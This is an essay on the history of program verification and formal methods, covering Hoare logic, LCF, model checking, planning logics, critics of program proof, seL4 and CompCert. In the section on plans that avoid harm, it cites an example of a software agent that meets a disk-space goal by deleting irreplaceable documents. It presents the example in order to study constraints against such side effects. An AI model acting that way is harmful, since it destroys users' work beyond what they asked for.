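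Real conditions mix arithmetic with arrays, lists and other kinds of data. Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen found a way to combine separate decision procedures, one for each kind, by having them exchange the equalities they deduce. The Stanford Verifier, which grew out of the work of Igarashi and colleagues, used a simplifier built on this method. The simplifier's modern successors are called SMT solvers, for "satisfiability modulo theories". One of the best known is Z3, which Leonardo de Moura, who later started Lean, wrote with Nikolaj Bjørner.

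Hao Wang had argued for using a good algorithm wherever one exists, and solvers use such algorithms on verification conditions, but heuristics remained necessary. When Boyer and Moore added decision procedures to their prover as separate components, they found them practically useless, because a conjecture almost never followed from arithmetic or equality alone. They had to integrate the procedures into the heuristic code that selects which known theorems to use.

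By the early 1980s, the largest mechanically verified program was a computer network interface with over 4,200 lines of code. Verifying it required proving some 2,600 conditions. Boyer and Moore put the cost of mechanically checking a program's proof at between 2 and 30 times the normal cost of development. They also noted that the user writes a program and a specification and gets back a mass of formulas that look like neither. If one of the formulas is not a theorem, the user must work out whether the program or the specification is at fault.

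### LCF and its small trusted core

At Swansea University, Robin Milner wrote a program that generated verification conditions, but his automatic theorem prover could not prove them (Gordon 2015, *Tactics for mechanized reasoning*). He decided that a person should direct the proof and the machine should carry out the steps, and said he was more interested in "amplifying human intelligence" than in artificial intelligence. He then took a job under McCarthy at the Stanford AI laboratory, where in 1972 he produced a proof checker for Dana Scott's Logic for Computable Functions (LCF).

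A user of Stanford LCF stated a goal and gave commands that split it into subgoals. The system kept every step of the proof in about one megabyte of memory, which large proofs could exhaust. The set of commands was fixed, and users had to trust that each one was sound.

Milner moved to Edinburgh in 1973 and solved these problems in a new version of LCF. Edinburgh LCF treats theorems as values of a special type in the programming language ML. Only the functions that represent Scott's axioms and rules of inference can create a value of that type. The system can therefore discard the steps of a proof and keep the theorem. In *From LCF to HOL*, Gordon compares this to a lecturer rubbing out early lines on a small blackboard to make room for later ones.

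Users could now write their own commands, which Milner called tactics. A tactic splits a goal into subgoals and supplies a function that builds the theorem once the subgoals are proved. If someone writes a tactic for induction and forgets the base case, the function will call the induction rule without one of the two theorems the rule requires, and the call will fail. Users therefore have to trust only the small core of code that implements the logic.

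That core can have faults too. HOL, a descendant of LCF, had rules for introducing definitions. The rules seemed obviously correct until Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently noticed that a definition could make the logic inconsistent, so that anything could be proved in it. HOL's developers added conditions to the rules, and Andrew Pitts then proved informally that the repaired rules were safe. McCarthy's answer to who verifies the verifier was that it is a single program, so people can put a great deal of effort into it.

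Several later systems grew out of LCF's code. Lawrence Paulson improved it at Cambridge, and Mike Gordon adapted the result to make HOL, at first for proofs about hardware. *Memories* (Paulson, 2022) reports that Gérard Huet used the same code for early experiments with the calculus of constructions, the logic that led to Coq, since renamed Rocq. Paulson grew tired of modifying the code for every new logic and began Isabelle in 1986 as a general framework. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) states that everything in Isabelle's main version still rests on Milner's proof kernel.

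Lean came much later, and its design is related to LCF's. Its logic is a version of the calculus of constructions, and it has a small kernel that checks every proof. Unlike Edinburgh LCF, Coq and Lean keep the finished proof.

### Boyer and Moore's prover

Unlike Milner, Robert Boyer and J Moore tried to make the proof fully automatic. In a history hosted by the University of Texas at Austin, Moore describes the prover they wrote at Edinburgh in 1972 and 1973 as the first general-purpose one designed for the mathematics of program verification. Resolution, the leading automatic method of the time, could not do induction. It could prove that a list of length 3 exists, but not that joining two lists produces a list whose length is the sum of their lengths.

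In July 1973 their program proved that a sorting routine always returns an ordered list. The routine sorts all the items but one, then inserts that item in its place. The program used induction and replaced the sorted part with a variable that could stand for any list. It then had to prove that inserting an item into an ordered list leaves it ordered. A second induction reduced this to the fact that of any two numbers, one is less than or equal to the other, and a third induction proved that fact. The proof took 57 seconds, with no hints from the user.

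That month, their list of unsolved challenges still included the other half of the sorting specification, that each item occurs as often in the output as in the input. The program proved this in time for Moore's dissertation later that year. From 1974 it could reuse theorems it had already proved, and users began to guide it by choosing which ones to have it prove first. The proofs listed in the University of Texas at Austin's *The Boyer-Moore Theorem Prover (NQTHM)* include one about a compiler for arithmetic expressions in 1976 and one about a microprocessor in 1985.

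### What came from AI and what came from logic

Verification and AI shared people and buildings from the beginning. King wrote his thesis at Carnegie-Mellon University, where Newell and Simon worked. McCarthy and Painter first issued their compiler proof in 1966 as a memo of the Stanford AI project, and Igarashi and colleagues published their work in the same series. At Edinburgh, Boyer and Moore belonged to the School of Artificial Intelligence, and Milner helped examine Moore's dissertation. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, ARPA, supported both Floyd's paper and the Stanford work. Funding did not always come through AI, however; Britain's Science Research Council paid for Edinburgh LCF.

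AI contributed most directly to the proof tools. Boyer and Moore used a form of Lisp as their logic, an idea they took from McCarthy, and Milner's group wrote Edinburgh LCF in Lisp. LCF worked back from a goal to subgoals, a method that was influential in AI at the time. The team behind the 4,200-line proof adapted a prover by Woody Bledsoe, an AI researcher whose work also influenced Boyer and Moore.

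AI researchers provided much of the machinery for finding and checking proofs, but the idea of correctness came from logicians and programmers. Turing had stated it by 1949, before anyone had written a symbolic AI program. In Denmark, Peter Naur published a method similar to Floyd's in 1966, having developed it independently. Floyd's conditions are formulas of ordinary predicate logic, the logic of "all" and "some", and Hoare wrote that he was applying techniques first used in the study of geometry. Mathematical logic was also the source of induction, the theory of recursive functions, and the logics of LCF, HOL and Coq.

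McCarthy thought that the two fields would need each other again once programs had to act in the world. *Mathematical Theory of Computation and Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1975) gives the example of a program that operates an anti-missile system. Whether the program works depends on radars, missiles and aerodynamics as well as on its code, so a proof must start from assumptions about all of them. Writing down those assumptions requires a language, and McCarthy pointed out that an AI program needs the same language to decide what to do.

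## Logic for systems that act: plans, time and agents

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, had already proposed a language for describing events outside the computer. They wanted a program that looks for a course of action, proves that it will achieve the goal, and only then carries it out. They also described a simpler "Missouri program", with the motto "Show me", which checks proofs that a person supplies and acts on the ones that pass. In both cases correctness is still a theorem, but one about what will happen in the world.

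### Situations and the frame problem

In McCarthy and Hayes's language, the situation calculus, a situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can write a whole situation down, so a program works with separate facts about it. A fact that can differ between situations is a fluent. For example, at(p, x, s) means that person p is at place x in situation s. The expression result(p, a, s) stands for the situation that results when p carries out action a, starting in s. An axiom about opening a safe then looks like this:

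has(p, k, s) and fits(k, safe) and at(p, safe, s) implies open(safe, result(p, opens(safe, k), s))

In words, if a person is at a safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open after the person uses the key.

A strategy can combine actions into a program with loops. For example, John leaves his office, walks 17 blocks south, turns right, and keeps walking until a street sign reads "Chestnut Street". To prove that this takes him home, McCarthy and Hayes replace every action a with the assignment s := result(John, a, s). The strategy becomes an ordinary program, so existing methods for proving programs correct apply. The variable that counts the blocks is in the computer's memory, but s stands for the world itself, so the computer can change s only by acting.

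The proof needs premises that no program text can establish, for example that the street runs south for at least 17 blocks and that the sign is in place. If somebody has taken the sign down, the proof is still valid, but John walks past his street and may never stop.

Another example from McCarthy and Hayes showed how many premises such proofs need. A person looks up a friend's number in the telephone book and then dials it. The premises are that the friend is at home, that the book lists the number, and that the caller has a telephone. These don't prove that the two will talk, because looking up the number might make the telephone disappear or send the friend out of the house. McCarthy and Hayes had to add a premise that the caller still has a telephone and the friend is still at home after the lookup. With n actions and m fluents, they might need as many as m × n such statements. For 50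 actions and 200 fluents that is 10,000, nearly all of which state that an action leaves a fluent unchanged. A description of an action must also specify what the action doesn't change, and they called this the frame problem.

One of their suggestions came from programming. Assigning a value to one variable leaves the others unchanged, so if moving is written as an assignment to a person's location, everything else stays the same without further axioms.

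Exceptions were harder to handle. A plan to telephone someone can fail because the page is torn out of the phone book, the caller is blind, or the telephone system is out of order. One can add a condition to exclude each exception, but there is always another. McCarthy and Hayes proposed an operator "normally", which lets a program draw a conclusion unless it has contrary information, but warned that the idea was very tentative. McCarthy and others later developed logics of this kind, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. Such a logic suits a program that has to act on incomplete information. But a proof that a plan normally works is weaker than Hoare's proof about division, which has no exceptions once y is above 0.

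### Planning operators and Hoare triples

STRIPS, a planner for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, dealt with the frame problem by a convention (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970). Each operator lists only the facts that it changes, and the planner assumes that all other facts remain true. This removed the need for axioms like the one in an earlier system by Cordell Green, which stated that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. Green's system might have to use that axiom again after every move.

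An operator that takes block A off block B and puts it on block C can be written as follows:

```
move(A, B, C)
  preconditions:  on(A, B), clear(A), clear(C)
  delete:         on(A, B), clear(C)
  add:            on(A, C), clear(B)
```

Here clear(A) means that nothing is on top of A. Suppose that A is on B, B is on D, and both A and C are clear. The planner deletes two facts and adds two:

| Before | After |
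|---|---|
| on(A, B) | on(A, C) |
| on(B, D) | on(B, D) |
| clear(A) | clear(A) |
| clear(C) | clear(B) |

The operator does not mention D, so B is still on D.

This has the shape of a Hoare triple, {P} S {Q}. P is the list of preconditions, S is the move, and Q is the condition that A is on C, A is no longer on B, B is clear, and C is not clear. The convention about unchanged facts adds many more triples, one for each fact R that the operator does not delete, stating that if R is true before the move, it is true afterwards. A planner that chains operators together therefore builds a small program and its proof at the same time, as Simon's heuristic compiler did with copying instructions.

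Unlike a Hoare triple about an assignment, which follows from the meaning of the programming language, a triple about a robot arm is a claim about the arm and is false if the block slips. Nilsson and Fikes therefore distinguish the operator, which changes the planner's description of the world, from the routine that moves the robot.

The convention can also go wrong inside the description. Suppose the planner derives that A is above D, because A is on B and B is on D, and stores this as another fact. Moving A to C makes the derived fact false, but the operator does not delete it. Nilsson and Fikes addressed this by storing every derived fact with the basic facts it depends on, so that the planner can detect when it is no longer justified.

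Vaughan Pratt's dynamic logic puts actions and facts into one notation. *A Proof-Checker for Dynamic Logic* (Litvintchouk and Pratt, 1977) explains that [a]P means P is true in every state in which program a can end, and ⟨a⟩P means P is true in at least one of them. Hoare's triple {P} a {Q} becomes "P implies [a]Q". The difference between [a] and ⟨a⟩ matters when an action has more than one possible outcome. If tossing a block at a shelf sometimes but not always puts it there, ⟨toss⟩on(block, shelf) is true and [toss]on(block, shelf) is false. A safe plan needs a statement of the form [a]P.

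### Properties of systems that never stop

An operating system or a set of traffic lights should keep running, so there is no final state for a postcondition to describe. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) proposed specifying the entire sequence of states instead. Pnueli presented this partly as a technical development of McCarthy and Hayes's ideas. His definition of a system requires only a set of states, a starting state, and a relation that determines which states can follow each state. He gave programs that drive robots as one example.

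Pnueli borrowed two operators from the logic of tenses. G p means that p is true now and at every later point. F p means that p is true now or at some later point. Two properties of a crossing with traffic lights are then:

G not (main road green and side road green)

G (car waiting on side road implies F side road green)

The upper formula expresses a safety property, that the two lights are never green together. The lower one expresses a liveness property, that every waiting car eventually gets a green light. In *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) describe safety as "nothing bad happens" and liveness as "something good happens".

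A single moment with both lights green breaks the safety property, so a tester might observe a violation. No finite observation can show that the liveness property has failed, because a driver who has waited an hour may still get a green light in the next minute. The induction used for Floyd's invariants can also prove safety. Proofs of liveness often need a fairness assumption as well. Where several processors share the work, Pnueli assumes that none has to wait forever while it is able to take a step.

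"Eventually" sets no deadline, so a light that turned green after a century would satisfy the formula. Pnueli raised the question of whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds, but left it aside. Other researchers later added time limits to these logics.

### Model checking

Pnueli proved that a program can always decide such questions for a system with finitely many states. In the early 1980s, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States devised an efficient way to do so, now called model checking. Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis independently devised essentially the same method in France. A model checker searches the system's states instead of constructing a proof.

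The crossing can serve as an example. Suppose that its controller has three states and starts in state 1:

| State | Main road | Side road | Car waiting on side road | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | red | no | 1, 2 |
| 2 | green | red | yes | 2, 3 |
| 3 | red | green | no | 1 |

The safety property is easy to check. The checker follows the possible steps from state 1, reaches states 2 and 3, and finds no state with both lights green.

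For the liveness property, the checker has to find every state from which a green light on the side road is inevitable. It starts with a set containing only state 3, where that light is already green. It then repeatedly adds any state whose possible next states are all in the set, until there are none left to add. State 2 can lead to state 3 but also back to itself, so the checker does not add it. State 1 is left out for the same reason. A car is waiting in state 2, and a green light is not inevitable there, so the property is false. The checker can also return a counterexample, the run 1, 2, 2, 2 and so on, in which the controller keeps the main road green forever.

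Suppose the designer now changes the controller so that state 2 can lead only to state 3. This time the checker adds state 2 to the set. State 1 is still not in the set, because a car may never arrive, but no car is waiting in state 1, so the property holds.

The logic that Clarke and Emerson used, called CTL, can also express that something is merely possible. From every state of the original, faulty controller, it is possible to reach a green light for the side road. That controller would therefore have passed the check if its designer had written "possible" where "inevitable" was needed.

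The user of a model checker does not need to find an invariant or write a proof, which were the hard parts of Hoare's method. When the system is wrong, the checker can produce a counterexample, which Clarke and colleagues call invaluable for debugging. The running time for CTL grows in proportion to the number of states and the length of the formula, but the number of states can be very large. Ten components with ten states each can have ten billion combined states, and a counter with n binary digits has 2 to the power n. Clarke and colleagues say that listing states one by one may be adequate for about a million states. To handle more, researchers represent large sets of states compactly or remove detail that does not affect the property being checked. With such methods, hardware companies came to use model checking routinely on large designs.

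The result applies to the model, and the model's table for the crossing does not include failed bulbs or drivers who ignore red lights.

### Checking the rules of an expert system

Symbolic AI also produced systems that needed checking, including expert systems, which give advice by applying if-then rules that programmers have collected from specialists. One expert system, ONCOCIN, advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic about patients on experimental treatments. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that searched ONCOCIN's rules for faults. According to Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, this program is generally believed to be the first verification tool for such systems.

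The checker takes all the rules that set the same value in the same context and makes a table of every combination of their conditions. Two rules that apply to the same combination conflict if they give different results and are redundant if they give the same result. If no rule applies to a combination, a rule is missing.

In their published example, somebody had just added one rule and deleted another. The rules set the dose of the drug cytoxan in one form of chemotherapy, using three conditions with two possible values each. The checker had no complaint about the four combinations in which the patient's blood counts were normal enough for a full dose. It flagged all four of the others:

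| Blood counts call for a lower dose | First chemotherapy cycle | First cycle after radiation | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | rules 667 and 67 are redundant |
| yes | yes | no | no rule |
| yes | no | yes | rules 600 and 69 conflict |
| yes | no | no | no rule |

Rule 69 conflicted with rule 600 because it reduced the dose for poor blood counts and rule 600 did not. Deleting either rule would remove the conflict, but if the system builder deleted rule 69, a patient with poor blood counts would get too much of the drug. The checker can also propose the missing rules, but it leaves the dose blank, and any number would fill the gap. A consistent and complete rule base can therefore still give bad advice, because the checker compares the rules with one another and not with the facts of medicine.

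The checker was still useful while ONCOCIN was under construction, because it pointed out rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked and could run before the rest of the system was ready for test cases. But Suwa and colleagues regarded only conflict as a sure sign of error. A combination may lack a rule because it cannot occur. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the paper, gives pregnant men as an example. Later checkers let experts state such facts. EVA, a tool from the Lockheed Corporation, could detect that a set of rules might classify someone as both male and pregnant, if an expert had declared the two incompatible. Preece separates verification, which answers yes-or-no questions like these, from evaluation, in which people judge whether the system performs acceptably on test cases. The quality of medical advice has to be evaluated in this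 way unless someone can write down what makes the advice good.

### Agents with beliefs and intentions

An agent that acts in a changing world may have to rely on information that is wrong. McCarthy and Hayes gave the example of a combination safe. Dialling the correct combination opens it, but a person can only dial the combination they believe is correct. A proof that the safe opens therefore needs the premise that the person's idea of the combination equals the real one.

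McCarthy and Hayes wanted to ask, among other things, whether a machine's beliefs are consistent, whether they are correct, and whether the machine does what it believes it should do. Belief-desire-intention logics, which Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed in the 1990s, can express such requirements formally. They extend a temporal logic like CTL with operators for what an agent believes, wants and intends. For example, one might require the agent controlling a pilotless aircraft to eventually turn away whenever it believes another aircraft is on a collision course.

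Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues model-checked agent programs that store their beliefs, goals and intentions as labelled data. The checker can look these up in every state it reaches, and it can try different sensor inputs. The resulting proof covers only the agent's choices given its beliefs. If an aircraft's radar fails and the agent flying it never comes to believe that another aircraft is near, the agent can satisfy the requirement and still collide. Verifying the choices separately is still sensible, because engineers can test the radar on its own, and perfect radar would not fix a fault in how the agent chooses its actions.

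McCarthy and Hayes warned that, for any single statement, it is easy to interpret a machine's states so that the machine counts as believing it. They thought one could test such attributions only together, as a whole system. In a belief-desire-intention program, the programmer settles the interpretation in advance by labelling the data, but nobody has done this for the activations of a trained network.

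### Plans that avoid harm

A planner may choose any sequence of actions that reaches its goal, including one with results that nobody wanted. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) describe a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents. They take their title from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, and ask how much of it a planner could obey.

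They added two kinds of condition to a planner of the STRIPS type, though with a richer language for actions. The stronger is dont-disturb. To protect files that have no backup, one writes:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) or isa(f, file))

For every f, if the statement in brackets is true when the agent starts, it must stay true after every action. A file may therefore disappear from the disk only if it is on tape.

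Suppose that the planner considers deleting paper.tex, which is not on tape. The deletion would make isa(paper.tex, file) false. Before adding any action to a plan, the planner works out when its effects would break a condition, and here the answer is "if paper.tex is not on tape". It then has four options:

- It can keep the action if the effect was already true at the start, as it would be if the file did not exist.
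- If the action has the harmful effect only in certain circumstances, the planner can make sure that they do not arise.
- It can add steps that make the effect harmless, in this case copying the file to tape first.
- It can reject the action and look for another.

The file exists and deletion always removes it, so only the last two are available. If there is no tape and no other way to free space, the agent must refuse the order.

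Unlike an invariant, a dont-disturb condition forbids only new violations. If it protects a set of files from being read and one of them is already readable, the agent need not do anything about that file. A user can therefore write any number of such conditions without making them contradict one another, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

The weaker condition, restore, has to hold only when the plan is complete. With restore(compressed(f)), an agent may uncompress a file to print it, as long as it compresses the file again afterwards. Direct orders override restore conditions, but dont-disturb conditions override direct orders. The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal and then adds steps to clean up. This can fail if the first stage chooses an action with effects that can't be undone when a cleaner action was available. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem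 in the cases they investigated, and they point out that most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are reversible.

The conditions cover only what somebody has thought to write. For example, an agent could free disk space by emptying paper.tex without removing it. This would destroy the document, but the backup condition would allow it because isa(paper.tex, file) would still be true. A sorting specification that an empty list satisfies has the same kind of gap. Even Weld and Etzioni made a similar mistake when they stated that dont-disturb(P(x) and not-P(x)) forbids any change to P. By their own definition it forbids nothing, because a contradiction is never true at the start. Two separate conditions, one for P(x) and one for not-P(x), would have the intended effect.

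Other kinds of harm do not fit the notation. An agent making an omelette should use as few eggs as possible, but dont-disturb and restore cannot express that. They also do not cover harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni considered extending the conditions so that an agent would prevent or clean up what other people do, but saw that it might tidy away things someone was still using. They also assume that the planner has all the relevant information about the starting state, that its actions always have the predicted effects, and that nobody else changes anything. They named weakening the assumptions of a static world and complete information as the most important open question.

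Much of the later work on side effects has been in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to obtain a high numerical reward. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed subtracting a penalty when an agent's actions prevent it from reaching states it could otherwise have reached. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed penalizing changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. With either method, the designer does not have to list everything worth protecting, but loses the guarantee of protection, since a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

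The designer must also decide what to compare the outcome with. Weld and Etzioni used the starting state, which is reasonable when only the agent changes things. In a busy office, that choice would penalise the agent for other people's work and give it a reason to undo or prevent that work. The designer can avoid this by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but the agent then needs an accurate model of how the office runs without it.

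## Critics of program proof, and the record since

In his 1989 draft on program verification, written as questions and answers, McCarthy asked whether he should give up, given that few companies used the method after almost 30 years. He answered no. By then, critics had argued that nobody would read the proofs, that the proofs did not address the world outside the program, and that no proof could guarantee how a physical machine would behave.

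### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis pointed out in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians rarely come to trust a theorem by checking a formal derivation. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal. Readers who find it convincing put it in their own words, generalise it and use it in their own proofs. This process tends to expose errors. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. In a later case, American and Japanese topologists reached contradictory results by long calculations. They exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's. Mathematicians favoured the American result only after a third group reached it by a different proof.

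De Millo and colleagues argued that proofs about programs are so long and shallow that nobody would show one to a friend or borrow an idea from it. Even for a small program, a proof can fill dozens of pages with simple substitutions. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier, gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED", and can only take the result on faith.

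De Millo and colleagues had other objections that would apply even if people enjoyed reading such proofs. A program's requirements start as somebody's informal wishes, so turning them into a formal specification must be an informal step too. Real specifications are also long and peculiar. The payroll of the French national railway, for instance, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. When a program fails, its developers change either the program or the specification to match the other, so the two stop being independent checks. Programs also change constantly, and the critics saw no reason why a proof should still hold after a single line changed.

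The critics also feared that proof would make designers careless. The designers of the programming language Euclid, for example, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

Some practitioners were relieved. Allan Pomerantz, who managed business computing at a Philadelphia company, thanked the journal for explaining "why I should not look for development of formal proof".

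De Millo and colleagues described mathematics well, but they assumed that a proof can increase confidence only if people read it. With a system like Edinburgh LCF or Lean, people need to read only the specification and the small core that checks every step. They can discuss, criticise and reuse both, even if nobody reads the 20,000 lines in between. The same reasoning now applies to AI-written proofs that are too long for anyone to read. An earlier version of the paper already called verification, as many computer scientists understood it, "bound to fail", but its introduction also predicted that social mechanisms could make verification more like real mathematics. The 1979 version said that no comparable social process could take place among program verifiers.

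The objections about specifications and change are harder to answer, because a proof checker does not make a specification shorter, more stable or closer to what people want.

### The model and the moon

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States after its radar picked up reflections from the rising moon. The officers who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

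Brian Cantwell Smith, a researcher at Xerox, used this case in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a conference of physicians on accidental nuclear war. Designers must use a model of the world that leaves most of it out. They write both the program and its specification in terms of that model, and a proof shows only that the two agree. It doesn't show whether the model fits the world, and Smith said that nobody had a theory of how to determine that. Even if the designers at Thule had proved that their software met a specification, they would probably still have overlooked the moon, because it was not in their model. A simulation would have left it out too.

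Smith also showed how a specification can miss its author's intention without any complicated world outside. Suppose that a program must factor a number, and the specification is:

Given a number C, produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C.

Suppose a specification asks for two integers whose product is C. A program that always returns 1 and C meets it. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, though the user wanted 2 and 7. If the specification also rules out 1 as an answer, the program can return −1 and −14. If it instead requires both answers to be greater than 1, no program can meet it when C is prime.

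A specification for a refrigerator might require an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, but then a customer who puts a running toaster inside, or pulls out the plug, could complain that the refrigerator is faulty. To exclude such cases, the specification has to describe proper use as well as the machine. Smith thought computer scientists should call their results "relative consistency" and give up the word "correctness", which he found "somewhere between misleading and immoral".

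He saw some use in the proofs, because people who attempt one have to state their model fully and often discover simple bugs while doing so. But he regarded a proof as extra insurance on top of experience in real use, and nobody could get that experience with the missile defence system the United States was then planning.

Later work on accidents supports him. The blogger egdaylight quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson as writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, most of these accidents would have happened even if the programs had met their specifications.

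### Programs on physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more sweeping claim in *Program verification: the very idea* (1988), writing that the success of verification as a general and completely reliable method was "not even a theoretical possibility". He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that a program in a computer's memory helps to cause physical events, and nobody can know in advance with certainty how a physical machine will behave.

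Fetzer's article drew many angry letters. The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the dispute for mathematicians in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) and concluded that Fetzer had rediscovered an old puzzle about applied mathematics. Any theorem applied to the world is strictly a theorem about a model, and people can rely on it as far as they have evidence that the model fits. For computers, that evidence is better than usual because engineers build them and know how they work. Barwise also thought that verification researchers sometimes confused a computer with the model of it, a mistake he called the "Fallacy of Identification".

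Paulson (2025) makes a similar reply in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. He notes that Einstein's E = mc² is also a theorem, and that it has had dramatic effects in the world. In his view, Fetzer's argument is valid only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary.

But people had come close to claiming that. In his draft, McCarthy wrote that the goal of program verification is to eliminate testing programs on cases. Barwise quotes Hoare as saying that one can in principle deduce "all the consequences of executing" a program from its text. This is true of an ideal machine that never fails. Fetzer was right to object if anyone took it as a promise about real computers, but he did not show that a proof is worth little on a machine that nearly always works.

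### McCarthy's control tower

McCarthy replied to De Millo and colleagues and to Fetzer by distinguishing illocutionary from perlocutionary specifications. He took the terms from the philosophy of language, where commanding someone to do something is an illocutionary act and getting them to do it is a perlocutionary act.

His example is a program that controls landings at an airport. It receives requests to land, and it can detect whether an aircraft has cleared the runway, whether one is too close to the aircraft ahead, and whether a pilot has acknowledged an instruction. It can clear pilots to land, or tell them to slow down or follow another aircraft.

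The illocutionary specification concerns only the program's inputs, outputs and data. For example, the program must not clear an aircraft to land until the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question, answerable from the program's text and the rules of the programming language. The perlocutionary specification, that the aircraft land safely, concerns the world. Whether it is met depends on the sensors, the radio, the pilots' obedience, the condition of the aircraft, and the absence of other aircraft that don't use the system.

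On this account, the claim that the aircraft will land safely rests on three others:

1. The program meets its illocutionary specification.
2. If it does, and if the assumptions about sensors, pilots and aircraft are true, the aircraft land safely.
3. Those assumptions are true.

A proof about the program establishes the first claim. Someone with a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft could also prove the second. The third needs empirical evidence, as in any other branch of applied mathematics.

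This answers Fetzer, because the computer's reliability becomes another assumption, which engineers can test. McCarthy conceded that machines fail, that manuals and compilers can be wrong, and that the verifier itself may have faults. He thought people would be much better off if machine failure were the usual reason programs did not meet their specifications.

McCarthy's distinction does not answer Smith's objection, which concerns the third claim. If the assumptions about the sky at Thule leave out the moon, the first two proofs can be flawless and the alarm will still be false. The distinction places such an error in the assumptions but provides no method for finding it. McCarthy also accepted that a formal specification may not describe what the customer wanted, and suggested only that redundant specifications help.

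He replied to De Millo and colleagues that verification is "a branch of applied mathematics and not a branch of sociology". That does not answer their point about long specifications that keep changing, which is largely a question of cost. They had also predicted, on cost, that it would be basically impossible to verify any system large and flexible enough for a real task.

### An operating system kernel and a compiler

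seL4 is an operating system kernel, the central program that controls a computer's memory and keeps other programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia announced a proof, checked in Isabelle, that its C code meets its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took 200,000 lines and about 20 person-years, including work on tools that they could use again. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only about two person-years. The proof therefore cost some nine or ten times as much as the program, which is within the range that Boyer and Moore had given decades before.

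De Millo and colleagues were wrong that nobody would ever verify a real system, but verification took so much work that verified systems remained rare. Smith reported an estimate that the planned missile defence would need ten million lines of code. At seL4's rate, verifying that much code would take about 23,000 person-years, even if the effort grew only in proportion to the length.

The seL4 team still tests its kernel. Klein told Paulson that they test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that it doesn't cover, speed, and how the kernel works with other software. They even test verified code, to confirm that the interface they specified is the one they intended.

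In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) had mixed feelings about the 1979 paper but believed that its good points still held. He stressed that a proof should explain why something is true and lead to new results, and he asked who proves that the specification is correct. Expecting explanation is reasonable in mathematics. But the 1979 paper had denied that program proofs could affect anyone's confidence, and someone who relies on a compiler may want confidence without caring about new theorems.

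One of Lipton's readers answered by citing tests of the CompCert compiler as evidence about confidence. CompCert translates C into machine code. Its developers, led by Xavier Leroy in France, proved most of the translation correct in the sense McCarthy had defined in the 1960s.

In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers using Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. Csmith avoids constructions whose meaning the C language leaves open, so each program should give the same result whichever compiler translates it. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong, so testers can detect bugs without a separate specification.

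In all the other compilers, the testers found many bugs in the middle part, which rearranges code to make it faster. CompCert's middle part is verified, and they found no such bugs there after about six years of processor time. The bugs they did find in CompCert were in unverified parts. In one case, the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, so the compiler produced instructions that the real processor does not have. This is a small example of Smith's problem, since the proof was correct for a model that described the machine incorrectly.

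Six years of random tests can't show that the verified compiler has no bugs left, a limit of testing that Dijkstra pointed out. But the same tests found errors in every other compiler tested, which is good evidence that proof made the difference.

### Bugs around the proofs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, went looking for bugs in three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several computers keep copies of the same data and must stay consistent although messages get lost and machines crash. The researchers read the code and documentation, wrote tests, and simulated faults in the network and the disks. They spent more than eight months searching for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found 16 bugs elsewhere:

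| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server expected to receive each request in one piece, and crashed when part of one arrived |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success for every program if the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | A test of consistency checked a condition that was always true |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

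One bug in Chapar arose because its algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the connecting code sent messages by a method that can duplicate them. For example, client A stores the value "NA" and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" elsewhere. If the network then delivers a second copy of A's first message, the server applies it again. Client C can then read B's reply but find "NA" where the request should be, so it sees an effect without its cause.

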